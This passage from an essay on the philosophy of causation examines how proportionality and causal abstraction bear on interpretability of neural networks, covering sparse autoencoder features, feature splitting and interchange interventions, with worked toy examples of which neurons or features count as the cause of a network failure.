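Franklin-Hall argues that also requiring relation stability, the tendency of a causal relation to hold when circumstances change, would not rule out long lists of causes. The long list for Sophie's pecking is less stable than "red" alone because it needs several conditions at once. Red targets make her peck only if there is light, and food may work only if enough air circulates for her to smell it. But we can write each condition into the variable, so that it lists a red target in good light, food in moving air, and so on. No background conditions are then left that could change. The new variable matches the effect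 one to one, covers every possibility and is as stable as a law of physics, but it gives almost no information about what happened to Sophie.

For the network, the corresponding explanation is that it was in a state that produces the failure. This is true whenever the network fails and false whenever it doesn't, so it is perfectly proportional. It explains nothing, since an engineer who reads it learns only that the network failed. Franklin-Hall compares such explanations to the one Molière mocked, that opium makes people drowsy because it has a sleep-inducing power. (Whether a disposition of a whole language model is equally empty is a separate matter.)

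Halpern and Hitchcock's ban on logically related variables rules out this explanation as worded, because a network can't be in a failure-producing state without failing. But we could replace the wording with a long list that never mentions failure: $f$ was at least 2, or a memory fault corrupted the output, or someone overwrote the answer. If we ignore such outside interference, the list reduces to $f\ge2$. This is more useful than the empty explanation because we can check it by counting neurons before the network answers. It is no more proportional, however, because the two descriptions are true in the same cases.

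Franklin-Hall concludes that the theory must limit which variables it allows. The limit could be metaphysical, allowing only "natural" properties, or it could depend on human interests. The philosopher John Campbell, for example, prefers variables that people can manipulate. This criterion would exclude few variables in a neural network, because researchers can overwrite any value in it.

### Which circumstances belong in one variable

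Blanchard thinks Woodward's theory can avoid the overshoot without such a limit. In that theory, the purpose of explanation is to identify interventions that would have prevented the effect. "Red" conveys everything that "scarlet rather than cyan" conveys, including that a cyan target would have prevented the pecking, and it adds what would have happened with other colours. "Red or fed or tickled" also adds information, but it no longer conveys that changing the colour alone would have been enough, because it leaves open that Sophie pecked because she was tickled.

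The difference is that a target cannot be both scarlet and crimson, while Sophie can see a red target and be tickled at the same time. Blanchard calls the first kind of circumstances alternatives and the second kind distinct. He argues that covering more alternatives improves an explanation, but covering more distinct circumstances need not. He adds that an explanation should not lump the factor that mattered together with others where intervening would have been useless. If Suzy's rock broke a window at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have done so, it is better to cite "above 3" than "3.8". Adding "or a bomb went off nearby" makes the explanation worse.

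In the network, $f$ can't be both 2 and 3, so we can combine $f=2$ and $f=3$ into "$f\ge2$". A memory fault could happen at any value of $f$, so we leave it out. This gives the answer we wanted for the feature.

In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald addresses the other half of the objection, about the scarlet and cyan explanation. A variable's values must cover every relevant possibility, and no two values can hold at the same time. The background to the inquiry determines which possibilities are relevant. If the target is a paint chip from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan, a variable with those two values is acceptable, and being scarlet is proportional to the pecking. Normally a chip could also be beige or olive green, so a variable with only those two values is defective.

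By this standard, $f=3$ is proportional if the three neurons always switch on and off together, since $f can then only be 0 or 3. If a researcher is allowed to overwrite neurons individually, $f$ can also be 1 or 2, and the proportional cause is $f\ge2$. As with McDonald's view of when a model is accurate, someone still has to specify what is possible.

Blanchard's reply is also difficult to apply to the neurons. We keep colour and tickling apart because either can change without the other, but the same is true of $n_1$ and $n_3$. Reporting only that $f$ was at least 2 leaves out the fact that switching off just $n_1$ and $n_2$ would have prevented the failure, while citing only that pair leaves out the failures that other pairs would produce. Each explanation contains something the other lacks, so Blanchard's first principle ranks neither above the other. His second doesn't help, because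 switching off any of the three pairs would have prevented the failure. The feature therefore loses the advantage over the pairs that the count of eight settings seemed to give it.

We would have more reason to call the feature $f$ the cause if the network computed it in one place where a researcher could set it directly. The four values of $f$ would then be alternatives in the same sense as the colours of a target, and $f$ would be more than our way of grouping three separate neurons.

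### When to accept some loss of information

So far we have merged only values with exactly the same outcome, but in real failures the outcomes seldom match exactly. Suppose the network fails 1% of the time when $f$ is 0, 3% when it is 1, 97% when it is 2 and 99% when it is 3. Each value gives a different failure rate, so strict proportionality requires us to keep all four.

Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, argue that it is often reasonable to merge such values. They call this lossy compression, the term for shrinking a file by discarding some of its contents. In their example, smoking 20 Marlboros a day for ten years carries a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking 20 cigarettes of another brand. A proportional variable would distinguish the brands. But someone who wants to avoid lung cancer shouldn't smoke at all, so they can sensibly use a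 variable with two values, smoker and non-smoker.

Kinney tests whether losing detail matters by how much a person would pay for the missing detail before deciding what to do. Suppose a network failure costs 100 and a repair that reliably prevents it costs 10. An engineer should leave the network alone when $f$ is 0 or 1, where the expected loss is 1 or 3, and repair it when $f$ is 2 or 3, where the expected loss is 97 or 99. Once she knows whether $f$ is at least 2, its exact value is worth nothing to her. If the repair costs 98, however, she should repair the network at $f=3$ but not at $f=2$, and the two-value variable does not distinguish these cases.

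The right amount of detail then depends on how someone weighs detail against simplicity, as well as on the network. Woodward wanted to avoid making it depend on particular people's interests. He finds the proposal mostly plausible, but notes that some compression loses practically nothing, as with the gas. When compression does lose something, he doubts that any single standard for how much detail to give up for simplicity or wider use is correct for everyone. Kinney and Lombrozo's argument at least gives a researcher a reason to use $f\ge2$ even when it fits imperfectly, provided she says what she wants to use it for.

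### A condition on causes or a measure of explanations

Yablo treats proportionality as a condition on being a cause at all, while Woodward treats it as something that makes one explanation better than another. McDonald calls the first view strong proportionality and the second weak proportionality, and defends the strong kind. Only strong proportionality can change whether something counts as an actual cause.

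Adding Yablo's condition to Halpern's definition would leave $f\ge2$ as the only cause among these candidates. It would exclude $f=3$, $H_1=2$, the state of the whole layer and the three pairs, because they all contain detail that the failure did not need. It would also exclude $H_1\ge1$, which is part of $f\ge2$ but would not have produced the failure without it. This would end the disagreement over the third neuron, which would no longer be part of any cause at either level, but the first two neurons would no longer be part of any cause either.

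That result is hard to accept when switching off two neurons would have prevented the failure. The survey gives two ordinary examples of the same problem. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, though any other poison would have killed him. Lucy destroys a sandcastle by dropping a rock, though any object with enough momentum would have done the same. If causes must be proportional to their effects, the cause of the sandcastle's destruction seems to be the movement of some suitable object rather than Lucy's action. The survey cites Carolina Sartorio's worry that causation would then have little to do with moral responsibility. An engineer who wants to know which component to repair has a similar complaint.

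McDonald defends such claims by arguing that they come with an unstated background. We normally assume that Socrates could consume hemlock only by drinking it. If he could also have eaten some, and could have done both, then eating needs its own variable. When we hold that variable at its actual value (he didn't eat any), his drinking does match his death. This works for Socrates because the other route was inactive, but in the network all three neurons were on. With $n_3$ held on, either $n_1$ or $n_2$ is enough for the failure, so the pair is still too specific.

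On Woodward's reading, all the verdicts in the table of five models stand, and proportionality affects only which of them makes the best explanation. That seems the safer way to use proportionality, though it does not resolve the conflict over the third neuron.

### When proportionality and stability disagree

Proportionality and relation stability can also favour different levels. Suppose some users run a pruned copy of the network without the connection from $n_3$ to the output. The full network fails exactly when $f\ge2$, but the pruned copy fails only when $n_1$ and $n_2$ are both on, that is, when $H_1=2$. If $n_1$ and $n_3$ are on in the pruned copy, $f$ is 2 and the network does not fail.

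For the original network, proportionality favours the feature. But both copies fail when $H_1$ is 2 and not when $H_1$ is 0, so stability favours the head. Franklin-Hall's recipe would satisfy both criteria with one variable, defined as $f\ge2$ with the connection in place or $H_1=2$ without it. With more kinds of copy, the variable needs more clauses and gets closer to a list of every state in which any copy fails.

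Hitchcock points out that the picture's weight in pounds also determines what it costs to ship, whether he can lift it and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. "More than 20 pounds" is useful only for the first hook. Similarly, if a second kind of error occurs only when all three neurons are on, a researcher who recorded only whether $f$ was at least 2 cannot predict it. Woodward accepts that a model with several effects may need finer variables than any single effect requires. He suggests judging proportionality for whole families of variables instead of one cause and one effect at a time.

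An engineer who has to fix only the original network can therefore use $f\ge2$. If she also has to write a warning for people with the pruned copy, she should tell them to watch the first head.

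## The view that learned features are a network's own variables

Researchers once expected a transformer trained on the board game Othello to track which squares held black pieces and which held white. Others later found that it tracked which pieces belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent, so the first group had looked for the wrong variables. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) cites this episode as a reason to let an algorithm search for a network's variables without telling it what to look for.

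If researchers can be wrong about a network's variables, there must be a fact about what those variables are. On the feature view, training determines the variables, and researchers have to discover them. We should then trust the causal model whose variables are the network's own features. The conflict over the third neuron would arise only because neurons and heads both divide the calculation in the wrong places.

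### Why a concept rarely has its own neuron

The search would be easy if every concept had a neuron to itself. According to the superposition hypothesis, it doesn't, because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. An activation $x$ with $n$ entries is then a weighted sum of many more than $n$ directions,

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j f_j,\qquad m\gg n,$$

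where $f_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly the concept is present. Almost all the $a_j$ are zero on any given input. This works because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly, though not exactly, perpendicular.

Two neurons are enough to show the idea. Suppose they store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad C=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

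A later layer can measure a concept by multiplying the activation by the concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. If only $B$ is present, the activation is $(-0.5, 0.87)$. The measurement is 1 for $B$ and $-0.5$ for both $A$ and $C$, which the layer can treat as zero. If $A$ and $B$ are both present, they interfere with each other, and each measures only 0.5. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together.

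Single neurons make poor variables in such a network. Suppose the network fails whenever $B$ measures more than 0.5, and $B$ is present. If we give the first neuron the value it has when $A$ is present, the activation becomes $(1, 0.87)$, $B$ measures only 0.25, and the failure disappears. The first neuron's value of $-0.5$ is therefore a but-for cause. But the neuron has the same value when $C$ is present, so its value doesn't identify which concept was responsible. The intervention also switched on $A$, which had nothing to do with the failure.

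### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from a large collection of recorded activations. It first encodes each activation $x$ as a long list of feature strengths:

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+c_i).$$

The weights $w_i$ and the constant $c_i$ determine which activations switch feature $i$ on, and the maximum ensures that no strength is negative. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these strengths. Each feature has its own direction $d_i$, and $b$ is a fixed offset:

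$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the recorded activations:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

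In the example with two neurons, we can describe the activation $(-0.5, 0.87)$ perfectly as one unit of $B$, with a total activity of 1. We can also describe it perfectly with one feature for each neuron, but the total activity is then $0.5+0.87=1.37$, so the penalty is lower for the concept than for the neurons.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the running sum halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

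They also tested whether the features simply matched individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Another language model then wrote explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used those explanations to predict further activations. By this measure, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons on average.

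A concept can make sense to people without the network using it, so the interventions matter more here. One feature was active on misspelled variable names, division by zero and other errors in computer code, but not on typos in English prose. When the researchers set the feature to three times its observed maximum, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they set it to minus five times that maximum and gave the model faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault.

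These settings are far outside the feature's normal range (the encoder never returns a negative number), so they are weak evidence about what caused any ordinary answer. Switching a feature off on a particular prompt is much closer to the but-for test. One prompt described John as wanting to be alone and asked how he felt. The two features whose removal most reduced the score for "sad" relative to "happy" stood for wanting to be alone and for sadness.

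### What splitting does to a verdict

The researcher chooses the number of features in the dictionary, and this number affects which features the autoencoder finds. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco. The middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven, an effect called feature splitting.

Suppose a language model answers "San Francisco" to a question about a different city, and gives that answer whenever the strengths of its San Francisco features add up to at least 2. The strengths below are invented for illustration.

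| Dictionary | Strengths of the active San Francisco features | Actual causes of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | the one feature |
| 4 million | 3 and 1 | the feature with strength 3 |
| 34 million | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | each set of three features |

The single feature in the smallest dictionary is a but-for cause of the error, meaning the error would not have occurred without it. In the largest dictionary, four active features together contribute what that single feature did. Preventing the error requires switching off three of them, so none is a but-for cause on its own.

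So far the dictionaries differ only in detail, but the middle one creates a conflict over whether the feature with strength 1 is part of a cause. In the middle dictionary it is not, because switching off the other feature is enough. If the largest dictionary leaves this feature as it was and splits only the other one into three, the feature with strength 1 becomes part of three different causes. The same thing happened to the third neuron. The feature and the network are the same in both cases, and we have only divided the other feature more finely.

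Splitting a feature is harmless when only one of the finer features is active on the prompt, because that one becomes the but-for cause instead. How often several are active together is an empirical question. Halpern's guarantee that a single-variable cause remains a cause when variables are added doesn't cover those cases, because the finer features replace the original one.

### Whether the dictionary has a right size

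In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether splitting stops once the dictionary is large enough, leaving the network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit divides into smaller ones.

To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger dictionary, one at a time, into a smaller one for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Some insertions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary must have lacked the information in those features. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and a dictionary of 768 had nothing similar. A causal model built on the smaller dictionary could not include that feature as a cause.

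Other insertions made the reconstruction worse because the same information was counted twice, so Leask and colleagues had to remove the overlapping old features first. For the same reason, we can't settle a conflict between two dictionaries by putting all their features into one causal model. The model would contain variables that nearly restate each other, like "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly".

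Larger dictionaries have a different fault. A network might represent colours and shapes separately, so that a blue square is one unit of "blue" plus one unit of "square" in a perpendicular direction. Describing it with those two features takes a total activity of 2, but a single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them takes only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The penalty that favoured concept $B$ over the neurons therefore favours a compound over the two concepts the network uses. A large dictionary has room for all such compounds, which a small one may lack.

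Leask and colleagues looked for compound features by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the feature directions.

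Breaking up a compound feature can affect a verdict differently from splitting a feature. If a wrong answer requires "scientist", "German" and "famous" to be active together, each is a but-for cause, so one cause becomes three separate causes rather than three parts of one cause.

The study covers only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. That advice is sensible for building a tool, but an analyst who wants to know whether a feature was part of the cause must still choose the variables.

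### The part that reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so the activation equals the reconstruction plus a remainder, $x=\hat{x}+e$, and the network uses both. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may have been in the remainder.

Much of what the reconstruction misses may not matter for the output. Leask and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 Small still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. On a scale where 0 means setting the activation to zero and 1 means leaving it unchanged, the score rose from 0.915 with 768 features to 0.980 with 98,304. But these scores are averages over ordinary text, and the score could be much lower on the rare prompt where the network fails.

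Suppose the reconstruction contributes 1.5 to a wrong answer's score, the remainder contributes 0.8, and the network fails when the score is 2 or more. Removing either contribution prevents the failure, so the remainder is a but-for cause. If a researcher leaves the remainder out of her model, the score is only 1.5 and the failure she wanted to explain doesn't occur in the model. If she includes it as a variable, her model is accurate, but one of the causes is a vector that nobody has matched to a concept.

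### Whether the features are the network's own

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose underlying directions they knew. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and each autoencoder's dictionary had exactly as many features as there were directions. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 99.9%.

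In a more realistic test, some directions were much rarer than others. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other methods found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Templeton and colleagues had seen something similar in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Features for rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, and an unusual failure may depend on one of them.

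Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models, whose true features are unknown, with some of the autoencoders' components held at, or close to, random values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones on standard interpretability tests (0.87 against 0.90), and scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of how precisely researchers can edit a model's behaviour through its features. A successful intervention on a feature therefore doesn't show that the network had that feature before the autoencoder was trained.

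One problem is that the autoencoder's loss depends only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them. If the three neurons of the small network always switched on together, the loss would be lowest with a single feature for all three, whereas if they usually switched on at different times, it would be lowest with one feature per neuron. In both cases, the network's failure depends on the sum of the three neurons, but the autoencoder is trained without that information.

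A feature can also be a real cause but have a misleading label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) largely reproduced Anthropic's basic experiments on the open model Llama 3.1. They found that one feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on the word "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead. An engineer who reported that the coffee feature had caused the word "coffin" might be right about the cause, but the label would mislead readers. Ronge and colleagues also found that the effects of adjusting a feature depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the adjustment and the context. They chose examples rather than a representative sample, so their work shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

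### Which unit for which purpose

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) survey the units that researchers use in causal studies of language models. These units are called mediators because the input affects the output through them. The survey judges units by whether a few of them explain a lot of behaviour, whether they affect only the behaviour in question, and whether the explanation remains faithful to the original network. For some purposes, people must also be able to understand the units.

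| Unit | Main advantage | Main drawback | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | few enough to test every one | contain too much at once | finding or editing where something happens |
| Neurons and heads | belong to the network itself, and can be listed | usually respond to several unrelated things | finding or editing where something happens |
| Single learned directions | fine-grained and easier to understand | may not be faithful to the network | explaining behaviour without a prior hypothesis |
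| Learned spaces of several dimensions | can capture a concept spread over many neurons | need a hypothesis and carefully matched prompts | testing a hypothesis |

Whole layers are also causes in an almost trivial sense, because replacing a layer's activations with those from another prompt has the same result as changing the prompt.

Mueller and colleagues review evidence that learned directions reproduce a network's behaviour more faithfully than the same number of neurons. Directions from autoencoders also worked better than neurons for removing bias from a model. But for steering a model's output, directions that researchers derived from labelled examples worked much better than those from autoencoders. Mueller and colleagues base their recommendations on what each kind of unit is good for, and they don't claim that any of these units are the network's own variables.

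Mueller and colleagues also expect that better units remain to be found. Language models represent the days of the week as seven directions arranged in a circle on a plane. An autoencoder might give each day its own feature, which would let a researcher switch on Monday and Thursday together, a combination that may not match any state the network uses. A single variable with seven values would avoid this. They also suggest looking for regions that cross several layers, such as all the components involved in grammar. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on judging autoencoders, proposes a framework of "atomic interpretable units" and reports that the framework reveals polysemanticity and redundancy.

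Another option is to build networks whose neurons each stand for a single concept from the start. Training would then determine the variables, but Mueller and colleagues expect such networks to need many more weights or to perform worse.

### What the feature view can still claim

Defenders of the feature view can blame many of these results on the autoencoder, which may fail to find features that the network does have. TopK's near-perfect score on the simpler artificial data shows that the method can recover true directions when they exist. The reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

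Defenders of this view can also accept that no dictionary size is the right one. Under all three San Francisco dictionaries, the model's information about San Francisco caused the wrong answer, but each dictionary divides that information differently. In the Othello case, dividing "black" and "white" more finely would never have produced "mine" and "theirs", so the problem there was not size. Training can therefore rule out some variables even if it leaves open how finely to divide the others.

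This more modest view does not settle whether the feature with strength 1 was part of the cause, because the answer depends on a choice the view leaves open.

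## The view that a coarse description must be checked against the network

We can test a coarse description even if we can't say which variables are the network's own. On the view behind causal abstraction, a researcher may use heads, features or whole layers as variables, as long as the coarse model correctly predicts what happens when she intervenes on the network itself. If descriptions at two levels both pass this check, we might hope that they also give the same cause for a failure.

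### Intervening and then summarising

Beckers and Halpern start with a function $\tau$ that turns each state of a detailed model into a state of a coarse one. For the neurons and heads of the small network, it is

$$\tau(n_1,n_2,n_3,F)=(n_1+n_2,\;n_3,\;F).$$

Every coarse state must be the summary of some detailed state, since otherwise the coarse model would contain possibilities that the detailed one lacks.

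Interventions are harder to translate because they fix some variables and leave others open. Beckers and Halpern take all the detailed states compatible with an intervention and summarise each one. If the summaries are exactly the states compatible with some coarse intervention, that coarse intervention is the counterpart of the detailed one. Setting $n_1$ and $n_2$ to 0 fixes $H_1$ at 0 and leaves everything else open, so its counterpart is setting $H_1$ to 0. Setting only $n_1$ to 0 has no counterpart, because it leaves $H_1$ at either 0 or 1, and no intervention on the heads leaves exactly those two values possible.

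The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention $i$ and context $u$,

$$\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big)=M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega_\tau(i)\big).$$

On the left, we intervene on the detailed model $M_L$ and summarise the result. On the right, we translate the context (with $\tau_U$) and the intervention (with $\omega_\tau$), then run the coarse model $M_H$. Both sides must give the same coarse state.

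An abstraction is constructive if each coarse variable summarises its own group of detailed variables, no two groups overlap, and every coarse intervention corresponds to at least one detailed intervention. Beckers and Halpern expect this kind to be the most common in practice. The example in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, which merges doses of aspirin that have the same outcomes, is a simple case.

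The head model passes this check exactly. Each neuron can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone, so there are 27 possible interventions on the three neurons. Of these, 15 have a counterpart among the heads, and the two routes agree for all 15 because the failure depends only on the total.

Other networks would not pass the check. Suppose a network counts $n_1$ twice, so that it fails when $2n_1+n_2+n_3\ge3$. With $n_3$ on and $H_1=1$, it fails if $n_1$ is the active neuron in the first head, but not if $n_2$ is. Both settings have the same counterpart, so no equation for $F$ in terms of the heads can give both results.

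### Swapping activations between inputs

Geiger and colleagues turned this comparison into an experiment on neural networks called an interchange intervention, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A researcher writes down an algorithm with a few named variables and proposes which part of the network holds each one. She then replaces the activation of one of these parts with its activation from another input and makes the same swap in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

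In one standard task with four items, the answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The algorithm has a variable for each comparison. The answer is "yes" for both AABB and CDEF. If we replace the left comparison in the run on AABB with the one from CDEF, the algorithm has one mismatch and one match, so its answer becomes "no". A network that also answers "no" after the swap has probably computed something like the left comparison, since neither input produces "no" by itself.

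These swaps test only activations that occur on real inputs. In the network that counts $n_1$ twice, the equation $H_1+H_2\ge2$ is wrong only when $n_2$ and $n_3$ are on and $n_1$ is off. If no prompt in the sample turns on $n_2$ without $n_1$, the head model scores 100% even though it isn't an exact abstraction.

Constructive abstraction also requires groups that don't overlap, which rules out grouping neurons by feature when features are stored in superposition, because those features share neurons. Beckers and Halpern give a similar example using a grid of 100 by 100 pixels. If one coarse variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half, we can't set them independently, because making the upper half entirely black makes at least 2,500 pixels in the left half black.

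For this reason, Geiger and colleagues apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and then reverse the function. Their map is essentially a rotation, which they train so that the effects of the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. If the concepts lie along perpendicular directions, each can have its own coordinates even when it is spread over many neurons.

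### How to measure an imperfect match

Most coarse models in science match the detailed system only approximately. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* defines the error as the largest distance between the results of the two routes, over all allowed interventions and contexts. An error of zero means the abstraction is exact. The paper's main example is a coarse model of winds and sea temperatures in the equatorial Pacific. One of the model's states corresponds to the climate pattern El Niño, but the model's predictions are only roughly right.

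The researcher chooses the distance measure used to judge a coarse model's errors. If the model describes people's height and gender, a researcher interested only in height can give errors about gender no weight. The same model can therefore be accurate by one researcher's measure and inaccurate by another's.

Judging a coarse description by its worst-case error may also be too strict. In principle, one could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but ordinary heaters don't do this. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* therefore also defines average errors, weighted by how likely each context is and how likely people are to carry out an intervention in each possible way.

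In the network that counts $n_1$ twice, the equation $H_1+H_2\ge2$ gives the right answer in seven of the eight settings of the neurons. If a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, the worst-case error is 1. But if researchers set $H_1$ to 1 by switching off $n_2$ nine times out of ten and $n_1$ otherwise, the average error on a prompt where $n_3$ is on is only 0.1.

But a small average error does little to ensure that a verdict about one failure is correct. When all three neurons are on in this network, switching off $n_1$ alone prevents the failure, so $n_1=1$ is a but-for cause. The witness is the setting with only $n_2$ and $n_3$ on, the one setting that the head model gets wrong.

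One can also build a coarse model that allows for the lost detail. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives a procedure that reconstructs detailed inputs from the coarse ones and then applies the detailed model's own functions. The resulting model is consistent with the detailed one on every counterfactual question about the coarse variables. For the head model, the procedure would need a rule for deciding which neuron is on when $H_1$ is 1.

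### An exact match that does not preserve verdicts

In the original small network, the match between neurons and heads is exact, so approximation can't explain any remaining disagreement. The two pairs of neurons that include $n_3$ still correspond to no actual cause among the heads, so even an exact constructive abstraction can fail to preserve verdicts about actual causes.

The problem is not simply that some interventions have no counterpart in the coarse description. Switching off $n_1$ and $n_3$ while leaving $n_2$ alone has none, but AC2 allows us to hold $n_2$ at its actual value of 1. This makes no difference to the network, yet it fixes the value of the first head, so the intervention now has a counterpart.

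| Intervention on the neurons | Counterpart among the heads | Does the network fail? |
|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ and $n_2$ off | $H_1$ set to 0 | no |
| $n_3$ off | $H_2$ set to 0 | yes |
| $n_1$ off, $n_2$ held on | $H_1$ set to 1 | yes |
| $n_1$ and $n_3$ off, $n_2$ held on | $H_1$ set to 1, $H_2$ set to 0 | no |
| $n_1$ and $n_3$ off, $n_2$ left alone | none | no |

The fourth row shows that both models give the same result for the intervention that matters. The pair $n_1=1\wedge n_3=1$ satisfies AC2 in the neuron model, as does the pair $H_1=2\wedge H_2=1$ in the head model. The models differ only on AC3, which the head pair fails because setting $H_1$ to 0 is enough by itself.

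Causal abstraction compares the results of interventions one at a time. But AC3 requires that no smaller set of variables would have been enough, and merging variables changes which sets count as smaller. For example, $\{n_1, n_2\}$ is not a subset of $\{n_1, n_3\}$. After the merger, the first set becomes $\{H_1\}$ and the second becomes $\{H_1, H_2\}$, so the first is now a subset of the second.

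Constructive abstraction does guarantee that if an event is an actual cause in the coarse model, there is at least one actual cause among the corresponding detailed variables. We can carry out the event's witness on the network by setting the corresponding groups of detailed variables to suitable values and holding other groups at their actual values where the witness requires it. The effect disappears there too, so the detailed variables in the groups we set jointly satisfy AC2, and removing the unneeded ones leaves at least one actual cause. An engineer who knows that $H_1=2$ caused the failure can therefore be sure of finding a cause among the neurons of the first head, but she can't conclude that the neurons in the second head were not involved.

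The check also doesn't determine how to group the neurons. The other two ways of pairing them also give exact constructive abstractions, although each drops a different neuron from the causes. The feature $f$ and the state of the whole layer pass as well. So someone who accepts every model that passes has to accept conflicting claims about what caused the failure.

The check supports a prediction about a repair. Setting $H_1$ to 0 prevents the failure in the head model, and switching off its two neurons prevents it in the network. However, *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example of a coarse model that meets Beckers and Halpern's definition of an abstraction without preserving "interventional validity", roughly the ability to predict correctly what happens when someone acts on the system. The paper argues that abstractions should preserve this ability,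 and that researchers have relied too much on intuitions about which models count as abstractions.

### Actual causes across models

Beckers and Halpern left open whether actual causation can apply across models, so that an event in a detailed model could cause an event in a coarse one. They thought this would be useful and planned to explore it. Later work is relevant to the question but does not settle the case of the third neuron.

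*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) shows how to put both levels into one model. One example contains the temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, with a constraint that ties them together. It is 35°C, and the patient will have heatstroke at 40°C. If a researcher sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104 while the Celsius variable still follows its own equation, the model has no solution. The researcher has to disconnect the Celsius variable from its equation first. The constraint then sets it to 40, and the patient has heatstroke.

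The constraints $H_1=n_1+n_2$ and $H_2=n_3$ would let neurons and heads share a model even if the heads are only names for sums of neurons. But Beckers and colleagues don't define actual causes for such models, and reusing AC2 unchanged would give wrong results. In their system, any statement about the result of an impossible intervention is automatically true. If we set $n_1$ to 0 while holding $H_1$ at 2, no state satisfies the constraints, so "the network would not fail" counts as true and $n_1=1$ becomes a cause by itself.

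We could repair this by requiring the intervention to have a solution. In the combined model, $H_2=1$ would then be part of a cause with $n_1=1$, as it was when separate units computed the head totals. This supports the neuron model's result for the third neuron, but only if we have already agreed to include the neurons.

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, make the choice of description explicit by defining causes relative to a language. Whether a cause is minimal depends on which other events that language can express. Unlike Halpern's definition, theirs allows causes with "or" in them, such as "at least one of these pairs of neurons was on". A researcher still has to choose the language.

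In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) starts from the view that claims about actual causes serve to communicate and learn causal models. He defines an event as a cause if the effect depends on it in some suitably simplified version of the model. For the broken bottle, the simplification removes the connection between Billy's hit and the shattering, so that the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. This seems related to the problem of levels, but his simplifications remove connections between variables and don't merge the variables.

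### When any algorithm fits any network

So far we have assumed that passing the check is difficult. Sutter and colleagues prove that it isn't if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for swaps between real inputs. The assumptions are that

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can,
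- no layer loses information about the input,
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output,
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, and
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each input then has its own activation in every layer, which an unrestricted map can treat as a label for that input. The map can then arrange the coordinates so that, after each swap, the rest of the network computes the predicted answer. The algorithm's variables may therefore appear to be in the network even when the match comes mostly from the map.

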